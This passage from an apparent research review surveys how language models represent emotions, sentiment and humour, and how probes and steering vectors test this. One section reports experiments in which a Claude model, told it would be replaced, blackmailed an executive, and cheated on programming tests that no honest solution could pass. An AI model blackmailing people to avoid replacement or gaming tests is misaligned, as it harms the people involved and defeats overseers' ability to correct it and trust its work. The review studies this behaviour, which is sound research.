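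Nearly 60% of the variation lies outside these two axes. Fear and anger, for example, are both unpleasant and intense, so telling them apart requires at least one other dimension. The exact percentages depend on the choice of words, though. A list with more synonyms for "happy" and "sad" would probably make valence look more important.

### Does the map hold for other models?

Two replications found much the same valence axis. In *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, Hollowell (2026) repeated the procedure on Gemma 2 27B with 205,200 new stories written by Claude. This version of Gemma had not been trained as an assistant, so the pattern does not depend on such training. In *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, Van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026) tested two smaller models that had been trained as assistants. They used only nine stories per emotion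 and compared stories written by each of the two models.

| Study | Model | Correlation with valence | Correlation with arousal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sofroniew and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| Hollowell | Gemma 2 27B | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| Van der Ben and colleagues | Gemma-4-E4B | 0.83 | 0.41 |
| Van der Ben and colleagues | Apertus-8B | 0.76 | 0.45 |

The last two rows give each correlation at its best layer, which inflates them somewhat. They also come from stories that Gemma wrote. With Apertus's stories, the correlation with valence hardly changed, but the correlation with arousal never exceeded 0.21 in either model. Hollowell does not count arousal as replicated either, because his 0.67 appeared only in late layers and only with all 171 emotions.

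Part of the valence axis exists before the model has processed any context. Hollowell found a correlation of 0.48 with valence but only 0.18 with arousal in the token vectors that Gemma 2 starts from. Perhaps individual words largely convey whether an emotion is pleasant, whereas its intensity depends more on how words combine.

The valence direction changes between a model's layers, so a direction from one layer may fail to measure valence at another. Van der Ben and colleagues found that the direction changed even where the emotions kept much the same arrangement relative to one another. They also found that valence became the main axis early in Gemma-4-E4B and then largely lost that position, while in Apertus-8B it emerged only in the second half of the model.

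All of these vectors come from model-written stories, which might express emotions more neatly than other text does. Maheswaran and Desarkar (2026), in *A Unified View on Emotion Representation in Large Language Models*, tested whether such vectors also work on other kinds of text. They gave Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B pairs of texts, only one of which expressed a given emotion, and measured how often the model's representation of that text lay further along the emotion's vector. Guessing would be right half the time. In Llama, vectors built from model-written texts picked the right tweet 76–86% of the time, depending on the emotion, compared with 68–87% for vectors built from the tweets themselves. Vectors from different datasets also pointed in similar directions in the later layers, although some pointed in opposite directions in Gemma's early layers.

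Maheswaran and Desarkar offer another explanation for the disagreement about which layers best reveal emotions. With no instruction in the prompt, a probe on Llama's activations for tweets peaked at 57% accuracy in the early layers and ended at 54%. With an instruction to identify the emotion, accuracy rose to 81% in the later layers. Emotion apparently stays readable into later layers when the answer depends on it.

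A model can have these representations and still be bad at working out complicated feelings. On a harder test with six possible answers per scenario, Llama chose the right emotion 26.5% of the time, and 42.5% when it reasoned step by step. Gemma scored 43.5% without step-by-step reasoning and 45.5% with it.

### Whose emotion is it?

A sad user may want a calm reply, so a chat model has to handle at least two emotions at once. Sofroniew and colleagues wrote eight prompts in which the user's emotion should differ from the emotion of a suitable reply. Values along the emotion vectors at the end of the user's message barely correlated with those just before Claude's reply (r = 0.11). The values just before the reply strongly predicted those during it (r = 0.87).

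The researchers then generated dialogues between two speakers, choosing each speaker's emotion independently. They computed one set of vectors for the emotion of the person speaking and another for the emotion of the other person. The two vectors for the same emotion were nearly at right angles, so "the speaker is angry" and "the other person is angry" are separate directions. However, the emotions were arranged similarly in both sets.

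Both sets of vectors seem to track a person's role at that point in the conversation rather than a particular character. The vectors for the current speaker were about the same whether the human or the assistant was talking, and they stayed similar when the researchers replaced the human and assistant labels with "Person 1" and "Person 2".

The model can also recover the emotion of someone the text only mentions. When two people in a sentence felt different emotions, a later reference to one of them, such as "her", reactivated that person's emotion in the later layers. Tigges and colleagues found something similar in two-character stories, where the model retrieved a character's attitude from the comma after a clause.

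Sofroniew and colleagues also looked for a lasting record of a character's emotion, readable at every token even when the character talks about something else. They trained a classifier to recognise 15 emotions in dialogues, including some where speakers hid their feelings. It identified hidden emotions correctly 76% of the time, compared with about 7% for guessing. But the ordinary texts it responded to most strongly contained little discernible emotion, which suggests that it had learned quirks of its training dialogues. The model may instead look up a character's emotion when that emotion is relevant.

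### Emotion vectors and behaviour

The emotion vectors also affect what Claude does. In one test, Claude plays an AI system at a company and learns from emails that it is about to be replaced and that the executive in charge is having an affair. An early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 blackmailed the executive in 22% of runs. Adding the "desperate" vector, at 5% of the typical length of an activation, raised this to 72%. Adding the "calm" vector at the same strength reduced it to zero.

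The researchers found a similar effect in programming tasks with tests that no honest solution could pass. Claude cheated in about 5% of runs when they subtracted the "desperate" vector and in about 70% when they added it. They call such patterns "functional emotions" and stress that they do not imply that the model feels anything.

These effects do not follow a single scale from negative to positive, so a monitor that measured only sentiment would miss the differences between them. Adding either "happy" or "sad" made blackmail less common. Adding anger made it more common at low strengths, but at high strengths the model tended to expose the affair to the whole company, which left it nothing to threaten the executive with.

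Some pleasant emotions do have similar effects. Adding "happy", "loving" or "calm" made Claude more likely to agree with users who were wrong, and subtracting them made it harsher.

### Why steering one judgement moves others

Two directions that are not at right angles affect each other. Suppose that the axis from ugly to beautiful is f and the axis from hard to soft is g, both of length one, with a cosine of 0.4. Adding α times f to the activation for "piano" moves it by α along f. It also moves it by

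α(f·g) = 0.4α

along g. If the model uses g to judge softness, a more beautiful piano also becomes a softer one.

Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026), in *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*, found this effect in Llama models with 3 and 70 billion parameters. They built 32 semantic axes, which are directions between opposed meanings. Each axis averages the differences within ten pairs of opposites. One axis, for example, includes both "good" minus "bad" and "great" minus "terrible". They then placed 360 words on every axis and compared the positions with a survey of 1,750 Americans, in which an average of 24 people rated each word on each scale. Across the axes, the correlations ranged from just over 0.3 to more than 0.8.

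The more strongly people's ratings on two scales correlated in the survey, the larger the cosine between the two axes also tended to be. The first three components explained more than 45% of the variation among the 32 axes in the small model and more than 33% in the large one. If the axes were all at right angles, any three dimensions could explain at most 3/32, or about 9%. Psychologists have found a similar pattern in human ratings since the 1950s, with three main dimensions for how good, how strong and how active something is.

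To test whether the angles matter, the researchers asked the models whether they associated a word more with, for example, "soft" or "hard", while steering only that word's tokens along another axis. The side effect grew with the cosine between the two axes, as the algebra predicts. Side effects were much smaller in the 70B model, but so were the intended effects, so that model is probably harder to steer in general and its concepts aren't necessarily more separate. An earlier study, *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings* (2025), found similar side effects from steering the token vectors that enter the first layer.

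These results partly answer the first section's objection that training does not determine the angles between concepts. Kozlowski and Boutyline also had to choose how to measure angles, but the angles they measured predict what happens when they steer the model.

Subtracting the part of f that lies along g avoids the side effect. The resulting vector, f − 0.4g, leaves softness unchanged and still moves the activation along f by 1 − 0.4² = 0.84. Du and colleagues likewise removed the sentiment direction from their tone vectors, which may help explain why nearly all of their sentences kept the right outcome.

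### Steering the mood of a story

The same thing happens with emotions in longer texts. In *Stories in Space*, Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3.1 8B read short stories one sentence at a time and rate, after each sentence, how well each of six emotions described the story so far, from 0 to 10. In one story, the happiness rating drops when a boy falls down a hole and recovers once he has rescued some creatures trapped underground. Linear probes predicted these ratings from the model's activations on the story alone, with a typical error of about one point.

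Reducing the ratings to two dimensions produced a map on which similar emotions lie close together. The distances between the six emotions on this map correlated at 0.92 with those on a map made from activations and at 0.93 with distances based on human ratings of valence and arousal. Six emotions give only 15 distances, so these correlations rest on little data.

Steering is a better test. Steering the model towards sadness also raised its ratings for anger and lowered those for happiness. Distance on the map predicted such side effects across all pairs of emotions (r = 0.65, or about 42% of the variation) and, less well, across story genres (r = 0.42, or about 18%). It did not predict them for an arbitrary set of concepts that included animals and magic, although the maps from ratings and activations still resembled each other (r = 0.71).

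Bigelow and colleagues point out that their ratings apply to the story as a whole. If the hero is miserable and the villain delighted, a single happiness rating has to cover both.

### Where one dimension is enough

One dimension is a good measure of how favourable a text is overall. The styles in Du and colleagues' texts have this dimension in common, and valence was the strongest axis of emotion in every model, at least at some layers. Kozlowski and Boutyline found that the first component of their axes closely matched the survey's main component, which runs from bad to good. The second and third components matched less closely when compared individually, but the three components together covered a similar space in the axes and the survey.

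A single direction can't capture everything people ordinarily mean by sentiment. More dimensions are needed to distinguish anger from sadness, and a speaker's anger from the other person's. Even the change from a negative text to a positive one varies with tone and audience. These further dimensions can't be adjusted separately, because steering one emotion or judgement also changes related ones.

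The match with human judgement is also only with the average respondent, because the survey combines about 24 people's ratings of each word into one position on each scale.

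## When does a readable direction show that the model uses it?

Suppose a linear probe separates jokes from serious texts with 95% accuracy. This doesn't establish that the model represents humour, or that it uses such a representation when it writes or explains a joke. The probe may respond to something that merely accompanies humour, such as the usual format of jokes. Even if the model does represent humour, its later layers may not use that information.

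*Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026) sets a separate test for each claim. The paper concerns models that control robots, but the tests work for text too. A property is "weakly decodable" if a probe can read it from new examples that resemble the training examples. It is "strongly decodable" if the same probe, without retraining, still reads the property correctly after experimenters change it in the input, such as by editing the joke out of a sentence. It is "steerable" if shifting the activation until the probe reads the new value makes the model behave as it would with the edited input. The 95% in the example shows only weak decodability.

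### Random labels

A probe learns from labelled examples, so a high score may reflect what it learned from them rather than what the model represents. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured this using probes that read parts of speech, in 45 classes, from a 2018 language model called ELMo. They also trained the same probes on a control task, which gave every word in the vocabulary a random class, so "dog" might always count as an adverb. ELMo can't have learned these classes from text, so a probe can get them right only by memorising which word has which class. Hewitt and Liang defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real classes minus its accuracy on the random ones.

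| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network with 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large network's 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo, because the network does nearly as well on meaningless labels. Comparing layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also change which one looks best. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% versus 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 versus 26.0).

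Barez and colleagues still present control tasks as a baseline for probes, despite criticism of them. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that a lookup table with no trained weights could solve the control task for every word in the training set. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that accuracy on random labels dropped substantially when the probes read a model with random weights. The control score therefore depends on how easily a probe can identify the word from the activation, as well as on the probe's capacity.

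Control tasks are harder to use for humour. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, notes that it is unclear how to apply them to properties of whole sentences. The word "dog" appears in many sentences, but a given joke usually appears only once in a dataset. Memorising random labels for the training jokes doesn't help a probe predict random labels for new ones, so every probe scores about 50% on the new jokes, and selectivity is just accuracy on the real labels minus 50. Accuracy on the training jokes isn't informative either. If activations have 4,096 coordinates, a linear probe can generally fit any labelling of up to 4,097 texts, so perfect accuracy on 2,000 training jokes is not evidence that the activations represent humour. A more useful baseline is the same probe trained on an untrained copy of the network. Belinkov cites several studies in which even random networks contained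 a good deal of information that probes could use.

### A probe for question marks

Random labels can't reveal a confound, a different property that correlates with the one being studied. Suppose a dataset contains 100 jokes, 80 of them in question-and-answer form, and 100 serious headlines, two of them questions. A probe that detects only questions classifies 80 jokes and 98 headlines correctly, so its accuracy is 89%. It will do as well on new texts from the same sources. But it will misclassify "Why do leaves turn brown? Because their chlorophyll breaks down" as a joke, and every joke without a question as serious.

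This is close to how researchers used to build humour datasets. *Laughing Heads* (Peyrard, Borges and colleagues, 2021) lists several that combine one-liners or puns with news headlines. The paper instead uses pairs of headlines from an online game where players make a satirical headline serious by changing as little as possible, such as turning "City opens new art jail" into "City opens new art museum".

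The task became much harder with most of the differences in form and topic gone. A classifier trained on the activations of BERT, a Google model from 2018, correctly classified 53.6% of single headlines, which is not significantly better than guessing. Training all of BERT on the task raised this to 64.5%. When models were given both headlines and had to pick the funny one, the best was right 77.7% of the time.

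Even in these pairs, surprise is a confound. Picking the headline to which GPT-2 gave the lower probability was right 70.4% of the time, slightly better than a classifier on BERT's activations for both headlines (68.9%). A direction that separates the two headlines in each pair might therefore represent surprise rather than humour. Testing it on surprising but serious headlines would help to distinguish the two.

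Testing a probe on another dataset often exposes a confound. *False Sense of Security* (2025) reports that one probe for harmful requests, in Google's Gemma 3 4B model, was 99.6% accurate on data like its training data, but only 29.5% and 34.2% accurate on two other collections of harmful requests. The paper also compares probes with a classifier that counts words and short phrases. If the two do about equally well, the probe may have learned only the wording.

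### Information that the model doesn't use

A probe can predict a property correctly without showing whether the model uses it. Belinkov describes an experiment that he and two colleagues ran on models trained for a task in which the property never varied. Knowing the property could not help with the task, but probes could still learn to predict it from the models' activations.

Whether the model uses information that a probe can read also depends on where that information is. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examines image models that count objects. In the last layers, a probe could read the count from the positions that show objects, but patching those positions hardly changed the answer. By then, attention no longer seemed to copy anything from them to the position that produces the answer. In the middle layers, patching the object positions did change the answer, although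 a probe could barely read the count from them. A failed linear probe therefore doesn't prove that the model lacks or ignores a property.

Probes are also an imprecise guide to the layers in which a model uses a direction. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports that in Chameleon-7B, a model for text and images, a probe along one direction worked throughout layers 0 to 15, but intervening along that direction had by far its clearest effect at layer 5. In a second model, BAGEL, the probe worked only in some layers, and intervening along a single direction had no effect.

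### Do probing and steering favour the same directions?

Researchers often steer a model with the direction a probe has found. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested whether this is a good idea in Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B. They studied truthfulness, using true and false answers to questions from the TruthfulQA test, and sentiment, using 2,000 Yelp reviews.

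The two jobs can call for different directions because a probe has to cope with variation within each class. Suppose that positive and negative reviews differ on average by (4, 2), but that within each class the first coordinate has a variance of 16 and the second a variance of 1. The first coordinate differs more on average, but it is also very noisy. The best linear probe divides each difference by its variance and gets

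(4/16, 2/1) = (0.25, 2),

which relies almost entirely on the second coordinate. If the values follow bell curves, a random positive review scores higher than a random negative one 94% of the time along this direction, compared with 81% along the difference in means. But the cosine between the two directions is only 0.55. If the model's behaviour depends on movement along the difference in means, steering with the probe achieves about 55% of the effect for the same size of push.

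Sadeghi and Becker built a series of directions between these two extremes:

w(λ) ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ Δμ.

Here Δμ is the difference in means, Σ describes the variation within classes and I is the identity matrix. A small λ gives a direction close to the best probe in the example, and a very large λ gives the difference in means. They tried 13 values of λ and the difference in means itself. Any strong push disrupts a model, so they compared the directions at strengths that changed its predictions on neutral Wikipedia sentences by the same small amount.

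In all six combinations of model and concept, the best steering direction was closer than the best probe to the difference in means. The best probes ranked a random pair of texts correctly 96–98% of the time, compared with 60–89% for the difference in means. The same pattern held in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept.

How well the best probe steers a model, compared with the difference in means, depends on the concept. For truthfulness, steering with the probe had only 21–64% of the effect of steering with the difference in means. For sentiment, the two worked about equally well, and directions between them were 27–56% stronger.

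That last gain depended at least partly on using different text for probing and steering. The probes used up to 120 words of each review, while the steering prompts contained only the first 24 words and the phrase "Overall, the experience was". When both used the steering prompts, the gain disappeared in Llama and Gemma and fell from 56% to 31% in Qwen. The best directions for probing and steering still differed in all six cases.

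An experimenter who steers along a probe direction and sees little effect can't conclude that the model ignores the property, because steering along the difference in means might have worked.

Sadeghi and Becker also transferred directions between models, using linear maps fitted to the models' activations on neutral text. A transferred probe kept 81–91% of the above-chance performance of the receiving model's own probe. A transferred difference in means kept 44–93% of the steering effect, and did worse than the corresponding probe in 11 of 12 cases. This suggests that directions for reading a concept are more similar across models than directions for changing it, but the evidence is modest. All 12 cases come from the same three models, the maps fitted the concept texts less well than neutral text, and nine cases were inconclusive by the researchers' preset criteria.

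### Steering vectors that push the wrong way

An average steering effect can hide failures. If steering moves six answers by +2 and four by −1, the average is +0.8, even though 40% of the answers moved the wrong way.

Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, found this pattern in two chat models, Llama 2 7B and Qwen 1.5 14B. They used 40 datasets of multiple-choice questions about traits such as sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. For each dataset, they computed a difference in means at the answer token and added it at seven strengths from −1.5 to +1.5. They then measured how much the model's preference shifted towards the target answer as the strength increased. The effect varied widely between questions in every dataset. In several datasets, the preference shifted away from the target answer on almost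 half the questions.

Part of the variation came from the answer format. Some vectors worked better when the target answer was "A", others when it was "B", and many worked better when it was "Yes" than "No". The researchers had balanced these options in the data, so balancing alone does not remove the bias.

Vectors that worked well under the original prompt usually still worked when the researchers added instructions to it, though less well on average. They transferred best when the model already behaved similarly under both prompts. That limits their use, since people often steer a model to produce behaviour it would not otherwise show.

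### What strength does

*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) explains some of what happens as experimenters steer harder. The paper analyses a simplified model mathematically and tests the predictions on 11 language models and 12 concepts, including "humorous".

As the strength α of a push along the direction increases, the probability of most words related to the concept rises, peaks and then falls, while that of a few keeps rising. The share of responses that show the concept mostly follows an S-shaped curve. For small α, the loss in general prediction quality grows with α², so doubling α roughly quadruples the loss. A moderate push therefore reduces general prediction quality relatively little.

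At extreme steering strengths, the prompt stops mattering. Adding a steering vector v at strength α to the original activation h gives h + αv, which points almost exactly along v when α is very large, whatever h was. The model then rescales its final vector before choosing a word. For "humorous", the most likely next words at a strength of 200 included "comedic", "silly" and "hilarious". A model can produce these words about humour without making a joke.

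The best steering strength also varies with the prompt, which may explain some of the unevenness that Tan and colleagues found. This variation doesn't explain why some answers moved the wrong way, because steering always makes the target concept more likely in the simplified model. In that model, each text expresses a single concept, but a vector from real texts may also reflect answer formats and other confounds.

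### Combining the evidence

Probes and steering are still useful because they tend to fail for different reasons. If three tests each have a 20% chance of passing a false claim and their errors are independent, the chance that all three pass it is 0.2³, or 0.8%.

When tests share a dataset, their errors are correlated. For example, a direction built from the question-heavy jokes above would do well as a probe, and steering along it might make the model write riddles, which a judge could easily count as humour. Computing the direction a third way from the same texts would not help, but using jokes from another source might. The evidence for sentiment is stronger in this respect, because a direction learned from template sentences also changed models' answers about real reviews.

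Interventions also need controls. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) cites earlier work saying that an intervention should change all of the model's information about the property and leave unrelated information alone. Random directions are another useful control. When Sadeghi and Becker steered models towards "I don't know", abstentions rose by 18–44 percentage points on questions where the models had been giving inconsistent wrong answers. Random directions with the same side effect still raised abstentions by 1–9 points, since almost any push can change an uncertain answer.

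A claim that a model represents and uses humour, or a structure of beliefs, should pass the following tests:

1. The probe clearly outperforms word counts and the same probe on an untrained network.
2. Without retraining, it works on texts from another source and on pairs that differ in little except the property. A probe for political belief, for instance, should work on texts that name no party.
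3. Changing the direction changes behaviour that depends on the property, and does so more than a random direction with the same side effect.
4. Related properties stay roughly where they were, so that more humour does not simply mean more surprise or more hostility.
5. The researchers report results for individual inputs and several strengths as well as the average.
6. The labels match the claim, whether it concerns the average reader, one person or a belief structure.

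## Do language models have an internal representation of humour?

A humour direction could show that a model recognises a text as a joke, that it represents how funny the joke is, or that it tends to joke itself. Each needs a different comparison. For recognition, researchers would subtract the model's average activation on serious texts from its average activation on jokes. For funniness, they would compare well-rated jokes with poorly rated ones, so that whatever all jokes have in common cancels out. For the tendency to joke, they would compare the model's activations when it writes playfully with those when it writes seriously.

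Recognising jokes, being inclined to make them and making them well need not go together. A chat model might recognise every joke in a conversation but answer each one seriously, and a model strongly inclined to joke might write puns that nobody finds funny.

### Two readings of one sentence

According to incongruity theory, which Kant and Schopenhauer supported, a joke sets up one reading and then forces another. This suggests that a model would have to represent both readings to recognise a joke. *Jokes Aside* (De Ponte, 2026) gives the example "Why is leather armor best for sneaking? It's literally made of hide." The question makes the reader think of hiding, and the answer adds the sense of animal skin. The second reading doesn't always depend on a word with two meanings. In another of De Ponte's examples, the way to stop a lawyer from drowning is to shoot him before he hits the water,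 so what sounded like a rescue turns out to be a killing.

Puns are the easiest jokes to test because both readings depend on one expression. *Pun Unintended* (Zangari and Marcuzzo, 2025) describes a pun by its pun word, an alternative word and the sense of each. In "I bought a boat because it was for sail", the pun word is "sail" and the alternative is "sale", which isn't in the text. In other puns the two are the same word, such as "hit" in a joke about a ball that gets bigger until "it hit me".

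A model that tracks both meanings of a pun should no longer classify the sentence as a pun when one meaning is removed. Zangari and Marcuzzo replaced "attention" with "ukulele" in a pun that relied on two meanings of "attention", and GPT-4o still classified the sentence as a pun.

They then tested seven models from 2024 and early 2025 on three larger collections. The first contained 632 puns and 632 non-puns that differed from them by a single word. The second contained 128 puns that the models were unlikely to have seen, each with a rewritten version that had no pun. The third was a cleaned-up version of a well-known collection from 2017.

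The scores below are F1 scores, which combine the share of puns a model finds with the share of its "pun" answers that are correct. Half of the texts in the first two collections are puns, so a model that always answered "pun" would find every pun and be right half the time, for a score of 2 × 0.5 × 1 / (0.5 + 1), or 67%.

| Model | New puns | One-word changes | Well-known collection |
|---|---|---|---|
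| GPT-4o, given a definition and six examples | 81.0% | 79.7% | 92.8% |
| GPT-4o, also asked to name both words | 86.9% | 83.3% | 87.3% |
| RoBERTa, trained on the well-known collection | 64.0% | 65.7% | 92.5% |

GPT-4o did well enough on the altered puns to suggest that it often finds the second reading. Asking it to name both words improved its scores on the two harder collections, where the non-puns closely resemble puns but have no second word. The same request lowered its score on the well-known collection, perhaps because it rejected puns when it could not name both words.

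RoBERTa, a smaller model from 2019, scored 92.5% on the well-known collection, but on the other two it did slightly worse than always answering "pun". Zangari and Marcuzzo plotted its embeddings, the vectors it computes for whole texts, on a two-dimensional map. In the well-known collection, puns and non-puns were partly separate even before RoBERTa had any training on puns. The clusters often corresponded to joke templates, such as sentences that begin "Old" and continue "never die". In the harder collections, puns and non-puns were mixed together. A two-dimensional map can hide a direction that separates two classes, but the low scores on those collections suggest that RoBERTa had mainly learned the templates.

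### Jokes that depend on sound

The link between "sail" and "sale" is their pronunciation, which written text shows only indirectly. Chen, Li and colleagues (2023) studied this problem in earlier models in *Can Pre-trained Language Models Understand Chinese Humor?*. One of their jokes relies on the Chinese words for "pay quarterly" and "stepfather", which have different characters but are both spelled "jifu" in pinyin, the system for writing Chinese pronunciation in Latin letters. Giving the models pinyin as extra input improved their performance on humour tasks, so they probably had too little information about sound without it. Zangari and Marcuzzo found that the newer models in their tests also had trouble with sound.

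Chen and colleagues also looked at which words in a joke most influenced a model's decision. People saw only some of these words as clues to the humour.

Training on labelled jokes greatly improved the models' results, but the models may have learned to recognise sources as well as humour. The serious texts included fables, diaries and stories about celebrities, which differ from jokes in many ways. The data also contained 18,709 jokes and only 7,709 serious texts, so a model that always answered "humorous" would have been right 71% of the time. In a separate task, the models had to distinguish real punchlines from ordinary endings written by a language model, so a classifier could have succeeded by spotting machine-written text.

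### Can models explain the joke?

A good explanation of a pun is better evidence that a model has identified both meanings than a correct "yes" is. De Ponte reports that GPT-4 could explain a joke in which Batman skips church and becomes "Christian Bale". It identified the actor who played Batman and the slang word "bail", meaning to skip something. But this is only one joke, and the model's training text may have included an explanation of it.

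Models explain some kinds of joke better than others. In *Comparing Apples to Oranges* (2025), Loakman, Thorne and Lin found that no model they tested could consistently explain every type of joke (cited in Turgeman, Shani and Shahaf, *One Joke to Rule them All?*, 2025). The jokes ranged from traditional puns to topical jokes, which also require knowledge of the news.

Even a perfect explanation of a joke doesn't show what the model represented when it first processed the joke, because the model might work out the second meaning only when someone asks.

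### Does learning one kind of joke help with another?

If a model used a single direction to recognise all jokes, training it on one kind should help it with the others. Turgeman and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning (further training on a new task) Mistral-7B and Llama 2 7B. Before fine-tuning, both models did about as well as guessing when asked whether a text was funny.

The researchers used four collections: joking questions about Amazon products, dad jokes from Reddit, headlines from the satirical newspaper *The Onion*, and one-liners. Each collection also contained serious texts, and the researchers trained on 5,000 examples, half of them funny. These are Mistral's accuracies, where guessing would give 50%:

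| Trained on | Amazon questions | Dad jokes | Satirical headlines | One-liners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon questions | 91% | 62% | 75% | 72% |
| Dad jokes | 69% | 94% | 68% | 71% |
| Satirical headlines | 65% | 56% | 97% | 62% |
| One-liners | 64% | 51% | 67% | 95% |

Mistral averaged 94% on the kind of humour it was trained on and 65% on the other kinds, where it kept only about a third of its advantage over guessing. Most of what it learned was therefore specific to the collection it was trained on.

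Models trained on dad jokes reached 68–71% accuracy on every other kind of humour, but models trained on other kinds did poorly on dad jokes. Turgeman and colleagues suggest that dad jokes are more complex, since many combine a short story with a pun or a cultural reference.

Another possible explanation is how the researchers obtained the serious texts. For dad jokes, they had GPT-4 Turbo remove the humour from other jokes while changing as little as possible. One joke's answer to why milk cartons can't walk is "Because they lactose". In the serious version, milk containers can't move because "They lack appendages". The serious headlines came from real news outlets, and the serious one-liners were proverbs, news headlines and sentences from a general collection of English. A model can learn to tell *The Onion* from a newspaper by its topics or style, but this won't help it recognise an edited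 dad joke.

GPT-4 Turbo wrote all the serious versions of the dad jokes, so some of the 94% may also come from recognising its style. Recognising that style would not help on the other three collections, where GPT-4 Turbo did not write the serious texts, so the 68–71% is fairly good evidence that different kinds of jokes have something in common. That common feature need not be humour, since surprise alone was enough to pick out most of the satirical headlines in the previous section.

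Training on three kinds of humour instead of one, with the same total number of examples, improved accuracy on the fourth by about 2 percentage points for Mistral and 4 for Llama 2. Dad jokes were again the exception, with accuracy falling from an average of 56% to 55% in Mistral and from 61% to 57% in Llama 2.

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, so these experiments show what the models can learn about humour but not whether a common direction existed beforehand. To find out, one could train a linear probe on the original model's activations for dad jokes and test it on the other collections.

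### How funny is it?

De Ponte turned incongruity theory into measurements and used them to try to predict how funny people find a joke. Some of the jokes followed the template "I like my X like I like my Y, Z", as in "I like my ice like I like my dreams, crushed". In a good joke of this kind, Z should go well with both X and Y, but the two combinations should be very different things, as crushed ice and crushed dreams are.

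De Ponte used two models that turn a text into a single vector, and measured similarity by the cosine between vectors:

- *Obviousness* is the similarity of X and Z, and should be high.
- *Compatibility* is the similarity of Y and Z, and should also be high.
- *Comparison* is the similarity of the two combined phrases, here "crushed ice" and "crushed dreams", and should be low.
- *Symmetry* is obviousness minus compatibility, and should be close to zero.

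These measures predicted ratings poorly. On 521 jokes that people had rated from one to five stars, the best classifier predicted the rounded average rating correctly 57.1% of the time. An earlier method based mainly on word frequencies and dictionary meanings reached 61.5%. A regression on the four measures did slightly worse than predicting the same rating for every joke.

De Ponte adapted the measures to 263 Reddit jokes, sorted into five classes by score. The best classifier was right 41.8% of the time, while always choosing the largest class, which contained 105 jokes, would have been right about 40% of the time.

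The highest-rated jokes did all have symmetry values near zero, and De Ponte suggests that good jokes need two readings that fit about equally well. The evidence is weak, because only 14 of the Reddit jokes were in the top two classes, and a group that small would contain few extreme values even if symmetry had nothing to do with funniness.

These failures provide little evidence about whether language models track both readings. Each of De Ponte's vectors summarises a finished text, whereas a language model computes activations at every word and layer. A model could also represent both readings perfectly and still fail to predict the rating, because many puns have two clear meanings but aren't funny.

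The ratings are also averages (4 to 57 people rated each joke in the set of 521), so they don't show how individual raters differed. De Ponte does cite earlier work that used word vectors to predict which single words a particular person would find funny.

### Finding a disposition to joke

The most direct evidence from inside models concerns their disposition to joke. A persona vector is a direction for a character trait, which researchers compute from text that the model itself has written. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, computed one for humour, which they define as a preference for jokes, wordplay or a playful tone over a plain style. Their method has four steps:

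1. They describe a character called Alex, who either "finds levity in everything" or is "constitutionally serious". There are five pairs of such descriptions.
2. They add one of 20 situations, such as "If Alex was asked to explain how a computer works", and the model continues the text.
3. GPT-4.1-mini scores each continuation from 0 to 100 for how well it shows the intended character and for whether it makes sense. The researchers keep only continuations that score at least 50 on both.
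4. They average the activations over the words the model wrote and take the difference in means between the humorous and the serious continuations.

The situations don't ask for a joke, so the vector should reflect a tendency to joke about ordinary subjects.

The researchers test the vector by steering the model with it. They express the strength c as a fraction of the typical length of an activation at that layer, so c = 0.3 means adding a vector 30% as long as a typical activation. The test prompts don't describe Alex's character. GPT-4.1-mini then rates how much more humorous the text has become.

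### When humour appears in training

Moskvoretskii and colleagues applied this method to 17 versions of the open model OLMo-3 7B, saved at different points in its pretraining. Pretraining is the long first phase in which a model learns to predict text, before developers train it as an assistant. Their main finding is that persona vectors form within the first 0.22% of pretraining, or about 13 billion tokens.

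Humour emerges later than that figure implies. The vector for an evil character was close to its full strength at that point, whereas humour "barely emerges by the end of pretraining". After 21 billion tokens, steering towards humour had some effect, but the text was often only mildly playful. The researchers suggest that joking requires language skills the model is still acquiring.

The comparison between traits isn't quite equal, though. In OLMo-3, the researchers used a steering strength of c = 0.3 for humour and 0.5 for the other three traits, and they steered humour at a different layer. They chose these settings to keep the text coherent, but the weaker steering may partly explain humour's weaker effect.

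Apertus-8B, an open multilingual model, responded better to steering towards humour. Its first available version comes from 1.4% of the way through pretraining, so the experiment can't show whether the vector formed earlier. Until the final versions, Apertus rarely wrote anything that the judge accepted as humorous when the prompt described a humorous Alex, but adding the vector still made its text more humorous. A model may therefore have a usable humour direction before it can reliably follow a description of a funny character. However, the early vectors may be less precise because they come from few accepted texts.

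The researchers also steered OLMo-3 with random directions and with vectors computed from shuffled labels. These had almost no effect, while the effects of the real persona vectors were 3 to 10 times as large. This is good evidence that the humour vector does more than disturb the model.

The definition of humour still depends on GPT-4.1-mini's scores. Two people compared pairs of texts that the model had scored far apart, one below 20 and the other above 70. They agreed with the model's ranking in 87% and 86% of the humour pairs, compared with 90–97% for the other traits.

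### When more of the vector means less humour

If a direction measures a disposition to joke, adding more of it should produce more jokes, up to a point. In *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026) tested vectors for 53 traits at six strengths in two open models, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b.

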